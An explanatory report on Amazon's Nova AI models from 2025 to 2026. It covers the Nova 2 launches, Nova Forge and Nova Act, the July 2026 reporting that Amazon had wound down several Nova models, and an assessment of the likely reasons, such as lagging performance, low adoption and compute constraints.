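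Two details of the test may have helped Sonic. Amazon told listeners to ignore the pause before each reply, and Sonic was the slowest of the three models. Artificial Analysis measured a median delay of 1.39 seconds for Sonic, 0.98 for OpenAI's model and 0.63 for Google's. Amazon also asked only Sonic to answer with emotion, wit and empathy, although it asked all three to be warm and playful.

Nova 2 Sonic improved most over the first Sonic in calling other programs. On a test of complicated requests that need several calls, its accuracy was 65.2%, up from 26.9%. Amazon measured GPT-Realtime at 28.7% because the GPT-Realtime API did not make several calls in one turn. OpenAI reported 66% for GPT-Realtime, about the same as Nova 2 Sonic's score.

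### One model for several kinds of data

Before Omni, a customer who wanted software to analyze product photographs and then generate an advertisement had to combine Pro and Canvas, and Canvas never received details that Pro left out of its description. Omni does both jobs. In Amazon's example, a marketing team gives Omni product catalogues, recorded testimonials and brand guidelines, and Omni generates the text and images for a campaign.

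Omni only partly fulfilled Amazon's 2024 promise of a single model for text, images, audio and video. It accepted all four but produced only text and images. Amazon called this combination an industry first for a reasoning model. Omni performed much like Lite on text tasks and cost the same for text. It was also good at transcription, getting 4.7% of words wrong on audiobook recordings in five languages, compared with 5.4% for OpenAI's transcription model and 6.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

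Its pictures were a large improvement on those from Canvas. Evaluators from an outside company compared images made from 1,000 prompts, without knowing which model had made which. Omni's win rates were:

| Compared with | Omni's win rate |
|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 85.8% |
| Flux-1 Kontext [pro] | 63.3% |
| Flux-1 Kontext [max] | 59.8% |
| GPT Image-1 (OpenAI) | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 39.2% |

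Omni did best against Canvas on pictures containing written words, which image models often misspell, scoring 94.8%. It still lost to the OpenAI and Google models overall. On an automated image-editing test, it nearly matched them, scoring 4.12 out of 5 against 4.20 and 4.24, but it was noticeably worse at replacing backgrounds. Amazon released no new version of Canvas or Reel alongside Omni, so customers who wanted Amazon's best image generation needed access to the Omni preview.

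### Nova Forge, step by step

Nova Forge offered a middle course between fine-tuning a finished model and training one from scratch. AWS argued in *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* that a finished model is hard to steer into an unfamiliar field, while training from scratch costs too much for most organisations. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said customers kept asking for a frontier model "that actually just understands my data", according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips*.

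A customer builds a model as follows:

1. It chooses a checkpoint, or saved copy, from some stage of a Nova model's training. A pre-trained checkpoint has not yet learned how to behave as an assistant. A mid-trained one has had a further round of training, and a post-trained one has also learned to follow instructions. Nova 2 Lite was the starting model at launch.
2. It uploads its own data and selects some of Amazon's training data to mix in, by category. For a coding assistant, AWS suggests code and reasoning.
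3. It continues the training on Amazon SageMaker AI, the AWS service for building models, using settings that Amazon has already tested.
4. If it wants to, it adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. A drug company could use its chemistry software to score molecules that the model designs.
5. It imports the finished model into Bedrock, where only that customer can use it. Its applications can then call the model like any other on Bedrock.

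Amazon calls the result a "Novella". Since Nova is closed, the customer still depends on AWS to run it.

The mixing in the second step is there to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of general skills when a model trains on new material. Many skills share the same parameters, so a change that improves the sorting of complaints can damage arithmetic. If all the examples are complaints, nothing in the training corrects the damage. With general data in the mix, it does. Suppose a share *p* of the examples comes from the customer. The training then, in effect, minimises:

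*p* × (error on the customer's data) + (1 − *p*) × (error on Amazon's data)

When *p* is 1, the second term disappears and nothing protects general skills. AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* recommends a customer share of 50% to 70% for most purposes. It suggests 80% to 90% for a well-defined task with plenty of data, though this puts general skills at some risk. For light specialisation or a small dataset, it suggests 20% to 40%.

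*Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (AWS News, 2026) describes how AWS's China Applied Science team tested the idea by having Nova 2 Lite sort more than 16,000 customer comments into 1,420 categories. The team measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model puts comments in the wrong category or misses ones that belong there. Training on the comments alone raised F1 from 0.387 to 0.554 but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 75% to 47%. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Training on a mix of 75% comments and 25% Amazon data left the MMLU score at 74% and raised F1 by 0.12 instead of 0.17.

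Mixing therefore preserved nearly all the general knowledge but reduced the gain on the customer's task by about five points. According to the study's introduction, reproduced by HKU SPACE, data mixing produced both the 17-point gain and the preserved knowledge, but no single model in the test achieved both. The experiment also tested only fine-tuning, so it does not show how much a customer gains by starting from an earlier checkpoint.

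Reddit used Forge to build a content moderation model. According to a Reddit speaker, whose conference session is summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) rose by 26 percentage points, and the number of missed threats fell by a quarter. Improving one of these measures often worsens the other, because a stricter filter catches more threats but also flags more innocent posts. Gains in both are therefore better evidence than a gain in either alone, although Reddit was an early customer speaking at Amazon's event.

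Forge cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025), and Newsio reported that help from Amazon's engineers cost extra. Trilogy AI's *Is Nova Forge worth it?* argued that mixing old data with new is a familiar technique, and that Amazon's only real advantage was its carefully chosen data. Trilogy AI's engineers built a small version with open-source tools and decided to keep using them. The criticism of the method is fair, but the data may be worth paying for, because a company that trains an open-weight model further must usually find its own substitute for the original training data.

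### Nova Act and the 90% figure

The new Nova Act ran on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite. Amazon trained it by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks in hundreds of simulated websites, where mistakes did no harm. To carry out a task, Act takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model with the user's instruction. The model chooses the next action, a safety filter checks it, and a program performs it in the browser. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete, up to 100 steps. Act can also pass a problem to a human supervisor.

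Amazon advertised 90% reliability for Nova Act on browser workflows that early customers had built, such as updating a customer's record in a sales database. The figure does not refer to a public benchmark or a random sample of office work. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* makes a broader claim of over 90% reliability "at scale". Amazon's launch announcements do not give the number of customers, workflows or attempts behind the figure.

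The 90% figure depends heavily on the choice of workflows. Early customers had time to adjust their instructions and good reason to automate the tasks that Act handled well. *Amazon Nova Act*, AWS's guide to the service's uses and limits, counts a workflow as successful if Act completes it as instructed, safely and without errors that someone must fix by hand. It also tells customers to measure reliability on their own workflows, since results vary with the website and the wording of the instructions. Act can therefore reach 90% after some work, but a new customer can't assume that it will.

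At 90% reliability, one run in ten fails. A job that depends on three such workflows in a row would succeed about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the failures were independent. Sola Systems, a start-up that used Act to reconcile payments and update medical records, ran hundreds of thousands of workflows a month. If its reliability was also 90%, it would have had 10,000 failed runs to catch or repeat for every 100,000.

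Errors do less harm in software testing, because a failed run does not charge a customer or change a medical record. The car rental company Hertz used Act to check that people could make, change and cancel bookings on its website. In Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work*, a Hertz director said that tasks that had taken weeks now took hours. Amazon's satellite internet business, Leo, had Act run each test once, then replayed the recorded actions without the model. The replays were three times faster and had no AI cost.

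### Who could use Pro and Omni

Any Bedrock customer in a supported Region could use Lite and Sonic from launch day, and AWS has set no end date for either, according to AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* and *Nova 2 Sonic*. Pro and Omni were not on general sale, but Forge subscribers got early access to both, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). Forge at first ran only in AWS's Northern Virginia Region, and its $100,000 annual fee came on top of the price per token. Business Insider later named Omni among the models Amazon had stopped developing.

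## What was reported in July 2026, and which Nova products remain?

On 28 July 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was phasing out most of its flagship Nova models and moving staff and computing power to a single new one. Much of the report has since proved accurate. Three of the four models it named reached their end dates in September, and the new model appeared at re:Invent in December, though under the name Ergo. But Amazon withdrew only four models and still sells seven, along with Nova Forge and Nova Act, so it did not wind down most of the Nova family. It is unclear what happened to Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, which Amazon announced as previews in December 2025 but left out of its later lists of models.

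Business Insider relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, some of them Amazon employees, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026). Other outlets repeated the story within hours, but they were summarising Business Insider, so their articles are not separate evidence. AWS's documents and Amazon's later actions are a better test of the story.

### The four models

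Business Insider named Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026) reported that Amazon had "begun deprecating" them. Deprecating a product means marking it for retirement while it still works.

AWS had already made the planned retirement of Premier, Canvas and Reel public. It gave all three Legacy status in March, and a copy of its retirement table from May, two months before the article appeared, lists an end date of 30 September for Canvas.

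The table did not give Amazon's reason for retiring the models. AWS retires models regularly, often because a newer version has replaced them. The first Nova Sonic also became Legacy in March, and its customers could move to Nova 2 Sonic, but Canvas and Reel had no successor on general sale. Business Insider's explanation was that Amazon had decided to use its staff and computing power elsewhere.

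Amazon had not, however, published an end date for Omni. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) noted this two days after the report and concluded that Omni's reported loss of priority was not a confirmed shutdown. The claim about Omni was probably the biggest news in the report, since Amazon had launched the model less than eight months earlier, but the claim rested entirely on unnamed sources.

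### "Keep the lights on"

Some employees told Business Insider that the four models were in "KTLO" mode, short for "keep the lights on". Engineers use the phrase for software that a company maintains for existing customers but no longer prioritizes developing.

KTLO describes how much work Amazon puts into a model. It is not one of Bedrock's official states (Active, Legacy and end of life), which determine who can use the model. A model could stay Active for years with hardly anyone working on it, so AWS's documents cannot show whether a model was in KTLO mode.

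The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* said the models would stay online for existing customers. For three of them, this made the situation sound better than it was. On the day of the report, Premier had 48 days left, and Canvas and Reel had 64. A customer relying on that summary might have seen no need to look for a replacement. eWeek gave the September dates and advised customers to finish testing alternatives before then.

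Amazon's later behaviour fits the employees' description. Amazon's guide to Nova, updated on 22 October, describes text, multimodal, voice and embedding models, but none for generating images or videos. Amazon therefore does not seem to have prepared replacements for Canvas and Reel for when they ended.

### The move to one frontier model

Business Insider's sources said that Amazon was moving resources from Nova to a new frontier model under Pieter Abbeel, an AI researcher who co-founded the robotics company Covariant and joined Amazon in 2024. According to eWeek, Amazon had named Abbeel head of Frontier Model Research (FMR) in December 2025, so the team predated the July report. *Amazon overhauls AI strategy*, Techstrong's summary of the Business Insider report, described the plan as a single effort that would receive talent and computing capacity.

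Business Insider also expected the new flagship to debut at re:Invent. The model might keep the Nova name, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. Amazon had not confirmed the date or given details of the model's design, performance or price.

The model arrived on 1 December, when Amazon (2026) published *Introducing Amazon Ergo* under FMR's name. The sources were therefore right about the team and the occasion, and they had left the name open. But the announcement does not show how much Amazon moved from Nova to FMR, because it gives no staff or chip numbers and Amazon could have built Ergo partly with new hires and new machines.

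The successful prediction makes the same article's claim about Omni more believable, but it should not count for too much. Amazon had launched Nova at re:Invent in 2024 and Nova 2 there in 2025, so an outsider could have guessed where the next model would appear.

Amazon designed Ergo for software engineering and agent work, which overlaps with Premier's uses. But businesses that used Canvas for advertisements or Reel for short videos still needed to find another product.

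### Amazon's reply

An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that AI models were still "one of the most important things we're working on". In a separate statement, Amazon told PYMNTS that it was continuing to invest in and support Nova, including Nova Forge. It added that it adjusts its range of models to customers' needs, generally supports models for long periods and gives customers clear guidance on moving to newer ones.

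The Next Web took the spokesperson's remark as rejecting the idea that Amazon was retreating. The remark does address that idea, but it does not contradict the reported facts. Amazon could consider AI models extremely important and for that reason stop developing four of them to concentrate on a better one.

Amazon's claim that it was still investing in Nova has some support. By 22 October it had released Nova 2.5 Sonic, a new version of its speech model. Amazon says it replies faster, is much more accurate when calling other programs and follows instructions better. Nova 2 Sonic had been slower than its OpenAI and Google rivals in Artificial Analysis' tests, but the guide gives no measurements for the new model, so it is hard to tell how much of that gap Amazon closed. The new model works in the same seven languages as Nova 2 Sonic.

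The explanation about customers' needs is harder to check. Amazon has not published how many customers used each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether demand for Canvas or Premier was weak. Amazon gave a similar reason for releasing Ergo. According to Mzekandaba, it said customers wanted to see a model from Amazon, particularly an open-weight one from a US company. Both statements could be true, but Amazon could also have used them to justify a change of direction it had already decided on.

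### Did Amazon wind down "most" of Nova?

Business Insider's claim was about most of the *flagship* models. That word disappeared in some of the coverage, including The Next Web's headline. The difference matters, because a count of the whole family gives another answer:

| Status in December 2026 | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | Premier, Canvas, Reel, Sonic | 4 |
| Still on sale | Micro, Lite, Pro, Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Nova 2.5 Sonic, Multimodal Embeddings | 7 |
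| Unclear | Nova 2 Pro, Nova 2 Omni | 2 |

The table lists the two versions of Reel as one model and omits Forge and Act, which Amazon now sells as services. Amazon has withdrawn 4 of the 13 models. If it has also withdrawn the two whose status is unclear, the total is 6, still less than half.

"Flagship" has no official definition, but it could reasonably mean the best model of each kind that Amazon had announced by July. That would include Nova 2 Pro for text, Omni for mixed text and images, Canvas for images, Reel for video and Nova 2 Sonic for speech, plus Premier as the top text model on general sale. Business Insider named four of these six, so "most of its flagship models" is fair, but "most of its Nova models" is wrong if it means that customers could no longer use them.

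Counting only the models under active development might make Nova look worse. In April 2026, AWS listed ten Nova models on Bedrock. The October guide adds only one, Nova 2.5 Sonic. Micro and Pro were still the December 2024 versions. This is weak evidence of a halt, since Amazon had also taken a year between its first and second generations of text models.

On that schedule, a third generation would have been due at re:Invent 2026, but the main new model there was Ergo. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) lists the conference's eight most important launches, and its introduction highlights a new chip and an open-weight model but no Nova product. Amazon may have announced smaller Nova updates that week, but Nova was no longer the main focus it had been a year earlier.

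### What happened to Nova 2 Pro and Omni?

Nova 2 Pro is the most puzzling omission from the coverage. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) introduced it in preview as "our most intelligent model for highly complex, multistep tasks." Business Insider reportedly did not name it among the models Amazon was phasing out, and eWeek and The Next Web did not include it among the products that would continue (Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act).

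Amazon's documents suggest that Nova 2 Pro never went on general sale. It is missing from AWS's April list of models and from the October guide, which calls the original Nova Pro Amazon's "most capable multimodal model" and recommends it for complex work. Amazon would have had little reason to write that if customers could buy Nova 2 Pro, which performed much better in the company's own tests.

The description is doubtful even without Nova 2 Pro. Nova 2 Lite accepts the same kinds of data as the original Pro, costs less per token, and scored far higher on Amazon's science and mathematics tests. It may use more tokens because it reasons before answering, so the original Pro could still be faster or cheaper for some jobs. But a customer with a difficult problem should probably try Nova 2 Lite first, despite the guide's recommendation.

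Omni is missing from the same documents. Business Insider's sources said Amazon had stopped prioritizing Omni, but nobody appears to have said anything similar about Nova 2 Pro. A 4 November copy of AWS's retirement tables lists neither model as Legacy or past its end date. This does not establish either model's status, because AWS may leave previews out of these tables. It also left both previews out of its April list.

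Amazon might therefore have closed both previews, or it might still offer them privately to some customers. Closure seems more likely, at least for Nova 2 Pro. A year is a long time to keep a model in preview, especially one that Amazon once presented as its best, and Ergo now does much of the same work for less than a third of Nova 2 Pro's preview price per output token.

The uncertainty matters most to companies that subscribed to Nova Forge partly for early access to the two models. The October guide promotes Forge for its saved training checkpoints, Amazon's training data and its tools for reinforcement learning, distillation and safety. It does not mention access to either preview.

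### Where the remaining products stand

Nova 2 Lite is the most important remaining text model. The October guide recommends it for customer service, documents and automation, and AWS's latest status listing still classed it as Active on Bedrock, with no end date. Nova Act and Forge also depend on it and would need another base model if Amazon retired it. Amazon therefore has a practical reason to keep the model, though not necessarily to improve it.

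Accounts of Business Insider's report differ on whether Amazon is still developing the remaining Nova products. eWeek described Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act as continuing in development. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported only that Amazon would continue to maintain them. Li also wrote that several employees said the company had disclosed little about Nova's future and that its direction was uncertain. The release of Nova 2.5 Sonic supports eWeek's account of the speech model. There is good evidence that Amazon still sells and supports the other three products, but less evidence that it plans major new versions of them.

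Nova 2 Sonic remains available alongside its successor, Nova 2.5 Sonic. AWS lists no end date on the model's page and promises at least six months' notice. The guide now promotes only the newer version, so new customers have little reason to choose Nova 2 Sonic, but applications that use it can keep running for now.

The original Micro, Lite and Pro are also still on sale, although most accounts of the July report did not mention them. *Amazon models*, an independent tracker, listed all three as Active in September. Amazon's October guide includes Micro and Pro but omits the original Lite, which suggests that Amazon wants new customers to choose Nova 2 Lite. Existing customers may prefer to stay with the original Lite because Nova 2 Lite is much more expensive.

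The guide also includes Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which does not compete with Ergo because it produces embeddings, not text or pictures. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, picture or recording, and items with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search program can compare these lists to find a photograph that matches a written description, or a passage of video that matches a question. The model accepts text in more than 200 languages, as well as documents, images, video and audio. It offers embeddings in four sizes, so a company with a large archive can choose shorter lists to save storage.

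None of the seven surviving models had a scheduled end date in AWS's November tables. With six months' notice, a retirement announced later could not take effect before May 2027. However, the tables are not completely reliable. They omit Premier from both scheduled and past retirements, even though AWS's page for the model gives its end date as 14 September. Customers who depend on an older model should therefore also check its status in Bedrock.

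## Why did Amazon narrow its model work?

When Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organisation in July 2026, it said it was "sharpening our focus" on the work that mattered most to customers. Reporters and analysts have offered more specific reasons. The evidence is strongest for lagging performance and low adoption. The executive in charge conceded in June that Amazon's models had not been at the frontier, and surveys of business customers show Nova with a very small share of the market. A shortage of computing power is also a plausible reason, but Amazon has published no figures on it. The claims about running costs and cheap open-weight rivals have less support.

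### From Alexa to a "model factory"

Amazon set up its AGI organisation in 2023, in the rush to build a competitive language model after ChatGPT appeared. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a theoretical system that would match or surpass human intelligence. Despite its name, the group always worked mainly on frontier models, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Its head, Rohit Prasad, had worked on the voice assistant Alexa since 2013. Former Alexa executives held nearly all the other senior posts, and one early aim was to revive Alexa (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*).

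Amazon brought in outside researchers in 2024 through two deals. It licensed the technology of Pieter Abbeel's robotics start-up, Covariant, and hired its team. Amazon did not buy Covariant, though some later articles call the deal an acquisition. It also hired several dozen people from Adept, a start-up that worked on AI agents, including its chief executive, David Luan. In December 2024 the Adept hires became the core of the AGI Lab in San Francisco, which produced Nova Act and had about 80 staff at its peak.

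Prasad's strategy was to build many models. In an autumn 2025 interview, published by the Seattle venture capital firm Madrona as *Inside Amazon's Model Factory*, he said Amazon was setting up "a model factory" to release many models in quick succession. It had released eight in eight months. The models could practice and improve in Amazon's internal applications. Prasad argued for building many models on the grounds that no single one does everything really well.

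Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had made a similar point when Nova launched. According to Fortune, he said that Amazon's own developers used Claude, Llama and Mistral models as well as Amazon's, and that there would never be "one tool to rule the world". That is mainly an argument for selling many models on Bedrock, which Amazon could do without making an image model, a video model and several sizes of text model itself.

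### The reorganisation and the cuts

On 17 December 2025, two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Jassy put the AGI organisation, chip development and quantum computing under one executive, Peter DeSantis. In a published message to staff, Jassy cited the advantages of optimising models, chips and cloud infrastructure together. DeSantis, who had spent 27 years at Amazon, led the launch of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, and the 2015 purchase of Annapurna Labs, which designs Amazon's chips.

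The same message announced that Prasad would leave at the end of the year, which Jassy described as Prasad's decision. The departure was a surprise because Prasad had just presented Nova 2 at re:Invent and had given no hint of leaving in a GeekWire interview there.

Abbeel took over Frontier Model Research (FMR), which Jassy described as "the team that builds the base model", the general model that developers adapt into more specialised versions. FMR therefore sat inside the AGI organisation and already did the central part of its work. Business Insider's sources said in July that resources were moving from Nova to FMR, which was, at least in part, a change of priorities within one organisation.

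Luan announced on 24 February 2026 that he was leaving. He said there was "incredible work to be done at Amazon", but that with AGI so close he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities (Bonifield, 2026, *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving*). By July, more than a dozen of the Adept hires, including Luan, had left.

On 22 July, Amazon confirmed that it had laid off part of the AGI organisation but did not say how many people. Later that week it confirmed it was closing the AGI Lab's San Francisco site and said that FMR's work would continue under Abbeel. Some coverage described the lab as an 80-person group when it closed, but GeekWire gave that figure as its peak, so the number affected was probably lower. The staff could look for other jobs at Amazon. Business Insider's report on the Nova models followed on 28 July.

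Amazon kept trying to build frontier models after it closed its AGI Lab, and it released Ergo four months later. Some headlines had presented the closure as the end of that effort. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* said the company had quit "a race it never led".

### Who gave which reason

Amazon's fullest public statement on the change came with the AGI job cuts. The company said it wanted to sharpen its focus and "move faster on what counts", and that this meant difficult decisions, including the loss of some roles. Its guide to Nova says only that it changes the range of models as customers' needs change. Neither mentions poor results, high costs or a lack of chips.

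Li reported that, according to Business Insider's unnamed sources, DeSantis chose to concentrate engineers and computing power on a few frontier models. Amazon has not confirmed this, but it is based on sources, whereas other explanations are interpretation. For example, PYMNTS's *Amazon Narrows AI Ambitions as Retail Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) suggested that Amazon might be trying to move its AI spending towards areas where it was already strong.

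DeSantis's interviews are more useful than the official statements because he gave them before the July cuts and so was not defending a decision Amazon had already announced.

### Nova was behind the best models

In June 2026, DeSantis conceded to CNBC that Amazon's models had not been "at the very frontier" for the largest and hardest jobs. He hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year", according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did not name the benchmarks or customers that would show whether Amazon had succeeded.

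This concession is strong evidence, because an executive has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of his own products. It also matches the test results, in which even Nova 2 Pro trailed the leaders in science and programming. But DeSantis was talking only about the most demanding work. He did not say Nova was a poor choice for sorting emails or answering routine questions, and Amazon has kept the cheap models that do those jobs.

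Amazon was behind, but to narrow its work it also needed a reason to think that one large effort would do better than several smaller ones. A company that is behind could instead spend more on every model, buy a competitor or stop building models altogether.

DeSantis had given part of that reason in an interview with Amazon's news site in early 2026. He said retail, Alexa, advertising and warehouse operations needed different things from a model, and one that worked well for shopping would not automatically work for Alexa. Prasad had concluded from these differences that Amazon needed many models, but DeSantis wanted one "flexible enough that each business can shape it" without damaging its general intelligence. He pointed to Nova Forge as an early form of this, which may help explain why Forge survived the July changes.

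He also said that Amazon needed "to think differently about what comes next" but was still working out what that meant. The interview shows that he was moving towards a single adaptable model about half a year before the cuts, but not that he had already decided to give up Canvas or Omni.

### Few businesses relied on it

The most detailed public figures on adoption come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. For its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US companies between 7 and 25 November 2025. They asked what share of each company's AI work used each model, then weighted the answers by company scale to estimate shares of spending.

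An earlier survey by Menlo Ventures (2025) measured usage and not spending. The investment firm a16z asked 100 chief information officers at very large companies to predict market shares for 2026, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reported. The results, in per cent, were:

| | Menlo, mid-2025 (usage) | Menlo, November 2025 (spending) | a16z, forecast for 2026 |
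|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | 40 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 27 | 53 |
| Google | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| All others, including Amazon | 23 | 12 | 11 |

Menlo put Anthropic first and a16z's respondents put OpenAI far ahead, so the order at the top depends heavily on who is asked. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a good reason to treat its figure for that company with caution. The stake matters less for Nova, because the two newer columns leave almost the same small share for all companies outside the top three combined.

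None of these surveys gives a separate figure for Nova, but Menlo's November results allow a rough estimate. Open-source models, which in Menlo's usage include open-weight ones such as Llama, had 11% of the market. If none of those models came from the top three companies, all other closed models, including Nova, had only about 1% combined. The real figure could be a little higher, because OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models and Menlo rounded its percentages. But Nova could have reached 5% only if those two companies had more than a third of the open-source total. Menlo found that Llama was still the most widely used open-weight model, so Nova's share was very probably below 5%.

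Share of spending understates how much customers use a cheap model. At late-2024 prices, a customer who sent equal amounts of work to Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have spent only about a fifth of the total on Nova. In the mid-2025 survey, which avoids this problem, Meta had 9%, DeepSeek had 1%, and Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and everyone else combined had 13%.

Amazon prefers to count customers, and Nova 2 had roughly 50,000 by June 2026, according to The Next Web. That number is compatible with a tiny market share, because a company that tries Nova 2 Lite on one small task counts the same as one that runs its whole support desk on it.

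Menlo's figures also suggest why low prices had not won Nova a larger share. Companies spent $4.0 billion on AI coding tools in 2025, more than on AI software for any other department. Menlo concluded that buyers of these tools cared little about price and would pay more for better results. Anthropic had an estimated 54% of the coding market, while Nova was particularly weak at fixing software bugs. This may help explain why Amazon decided to build its next model for software engineering.

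Low adoption explains less well why Amazon dropped the particular models it did. Nova as a whole had a small share, but Amazon kept some of the models, and it has not published usage figures for individual models.

### Running costs and what Amazon got for them

The Next Web wrote in its July article on the Nova wind-down that Amazon's models had "proved expensive to run for the value they returned", but it gave no figures. Amazon does not publish what each model costs to run, and the prices it charges are a poor guide to those costs.

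The claim is plausible for models with few users, because a little-used large model can lose money even at a high price per token. To answer quickly, a host has to keep the model's parameters in the memory of its AI chips, and it pays for those chips whether or not requests arrive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the machines for one copy of Premier cost $40 an hour. Summarising a 3,000-token report in 500 tokens brought in about 1.4 cents at Premier's prices, so Amazon would need some 2,900 such requests an hour to cover the machines. It would lose about $36 an hour with only 290 requests, but could make a large profit with 29,000 if the machines could handle them all.

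Withdrawing a model reduces that cost, but stopping its development does not, because a model in "keep the lights on" mode still occupies chips. High running costs could help explain why Amazon removed Premier, Canvas and Reel in September, but not why it stopped developing Omni. They are also consistent with Amazon keeping Micro and Lite, which are probably much smaller and cheaper to host.

Nova's possible revenue was modest by Amazon's standards. Menlo estimated that businesses spent $12.5 billion on access to foundation models in 2025, so each percentage point of that market was worth about $125 million a year. This is only a rough guide to Nova's revenue, since Menlo's total excludes some spending on model-hosting services from companies such as AWS. By comparison, Anthropic alone has pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over a decade.

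Amazon also had a general reason to look closely at its spending. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investments such as data centres, fell by 95% in the first quarter of 2026. It had cut 16,000 jobs across the company in January. But those pressures applied to all of Amazon and did not lead to cuts everywhere. In the same period as the AGI cuts, it was putting $1 billion into a programme that sends AWS engineers to help customers build AI agents.

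At a conference in Paris on 17 June, DeSantis said that AI models had become about ten times more efficient in a year or two and needed to improve by "a couple more orders of magnitude", or roughly another hundredfold. He expected much of the gain to come from designing models and chips together. In remarks published by Amazon, he said that if chip designers don't tell model builders what a new chip will do, the builders start the necessary research only when the chip is ready and lose months. Such coordination is easier with one main model than with a dozen. This is an inference, since DeSantis was speaking about chips and models in general and did not mention Nova's running costs.

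### Computing power and people

Amazon can run short of AI chips even though it owns an enormous number of them, because every chip it uses to train its own models is one that AWS cannot rent to customers. Competition for the chips grew in April 2026, when Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

Training one large model also requires a great deal of computing power in one place. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations needed to train a language model at:

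*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For a given amount of computing power, developers usually get good results by increasing the two together. If Amazon divided its computing power equally among four models, each would get a quarter of *C* and could have only half as many parameters and half as many training tokens as a single model that used it all. More computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements, so the single model would not be four times as good. But a company trying to catch the leaders needs its best model to be as good as possible, and training four average ones doesn't help much.

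DeSantis himself said in an early 2026 interview that future models would need "a large amount of capital and compute", but only Business Insider's sources linked this to the decision to drop particular models. In the same interview, he promoted Amazon's "world-class compute resources" as a reason for scientists to join. The two remarks are compatible because Amazon could have plenty of chips for ordinary research but too few for several frontier models at once.

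It is unclear how much computing power the July decision freed. Amazon had not announced a new generation of Canvas or Reel since 2024, so by 2026 it may have been using little to train them. Omni was newer and probably used more. Omni's reported loss of priority is the change that a shortage of computing power explains best, because the model was promising and Amazon had launched it only months earlier.

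Amazon kept working on speech and released Nova 2.5 Sonic by October, so it was not concentrating all its resources on text. It seems to have kept this second line of work because it had a clear use for the results. Alexa is a large business that depends on conversation, and Amazon has no comparable need to generate pictures and videos. DeSantis also told the Paris audience that AI must learn to react as quickly as people do when they talk, on what he called "a 40-millisecond clock".

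Amazon may have been short of the particular researchers it wanted for the new model, as well as chips. Between December and July, the AGI organisation lost Prasad, Luan and many of the Adept researchers, plausibly leaving too few experts to support so many models. Any shortage must have been of particular researchers rather than staff in general, because Amazon then laid off more of the organisation's staff.

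### Pressure from open-weight models

On 10 July 2026, less than three weeks before the Business Insider report, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said customers were moving from "bigger expensive models" to cheaper open-source ones. *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* (Nolan, 2026) linked the change to companies' worries about growing AI bills.

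This threatened Nova's main selling point, its low price. If customers can rent a good open-weight model for less than Nova Pro and switch hosts whenever they like, price is no longer a reason to accept a closed model from Amazon. Premier was in a worse position because it was neither cheap nor among the best models.

But survey evidence from 2025 suggests the opposite. Menlo found that the open-source share of the business market had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year, partly because Meta had released no major new version of Llama since April. Chinese models had improved quickly but accounted for only 1%. They were much more popular with start-ups and independent developers. Some well-known companies also used them, including Airbnb, which relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer-facing features. The shift that Vogels described may have reached large companies only in 2026, or he may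 have had different customers in mind. He was also speaking for Amazon, which rents out open-weight models.

Even if he was right, price competition does not explain which models Amazon kept. It should have put the most pressure on cheap text models, yet Micro, Lite and Pro are all still on sale. Competition from open-weight models better explains why Amazon gave Ergo public weights and a low price than why it stopped developing a video generator.

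### Failure or focus?

*Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* (Wilkins, 2026) gave the harshest account of the July news, calling Amazon's language models "a bust". It wrongly credits Business Insider's report to Bloomberg and wrongly implies that Amazon had stopped work on Nova's text models generally. But a lot of evidence supports its basic charge of failure. After two and a half years under Prasad, the AGI organisation had produced a dozen models and won a very small share of the market. DeSantis admitted that the models were not at the frontier. Failure also explains the layoffs and the lack of any successor to Canvas or Reel on general sale.

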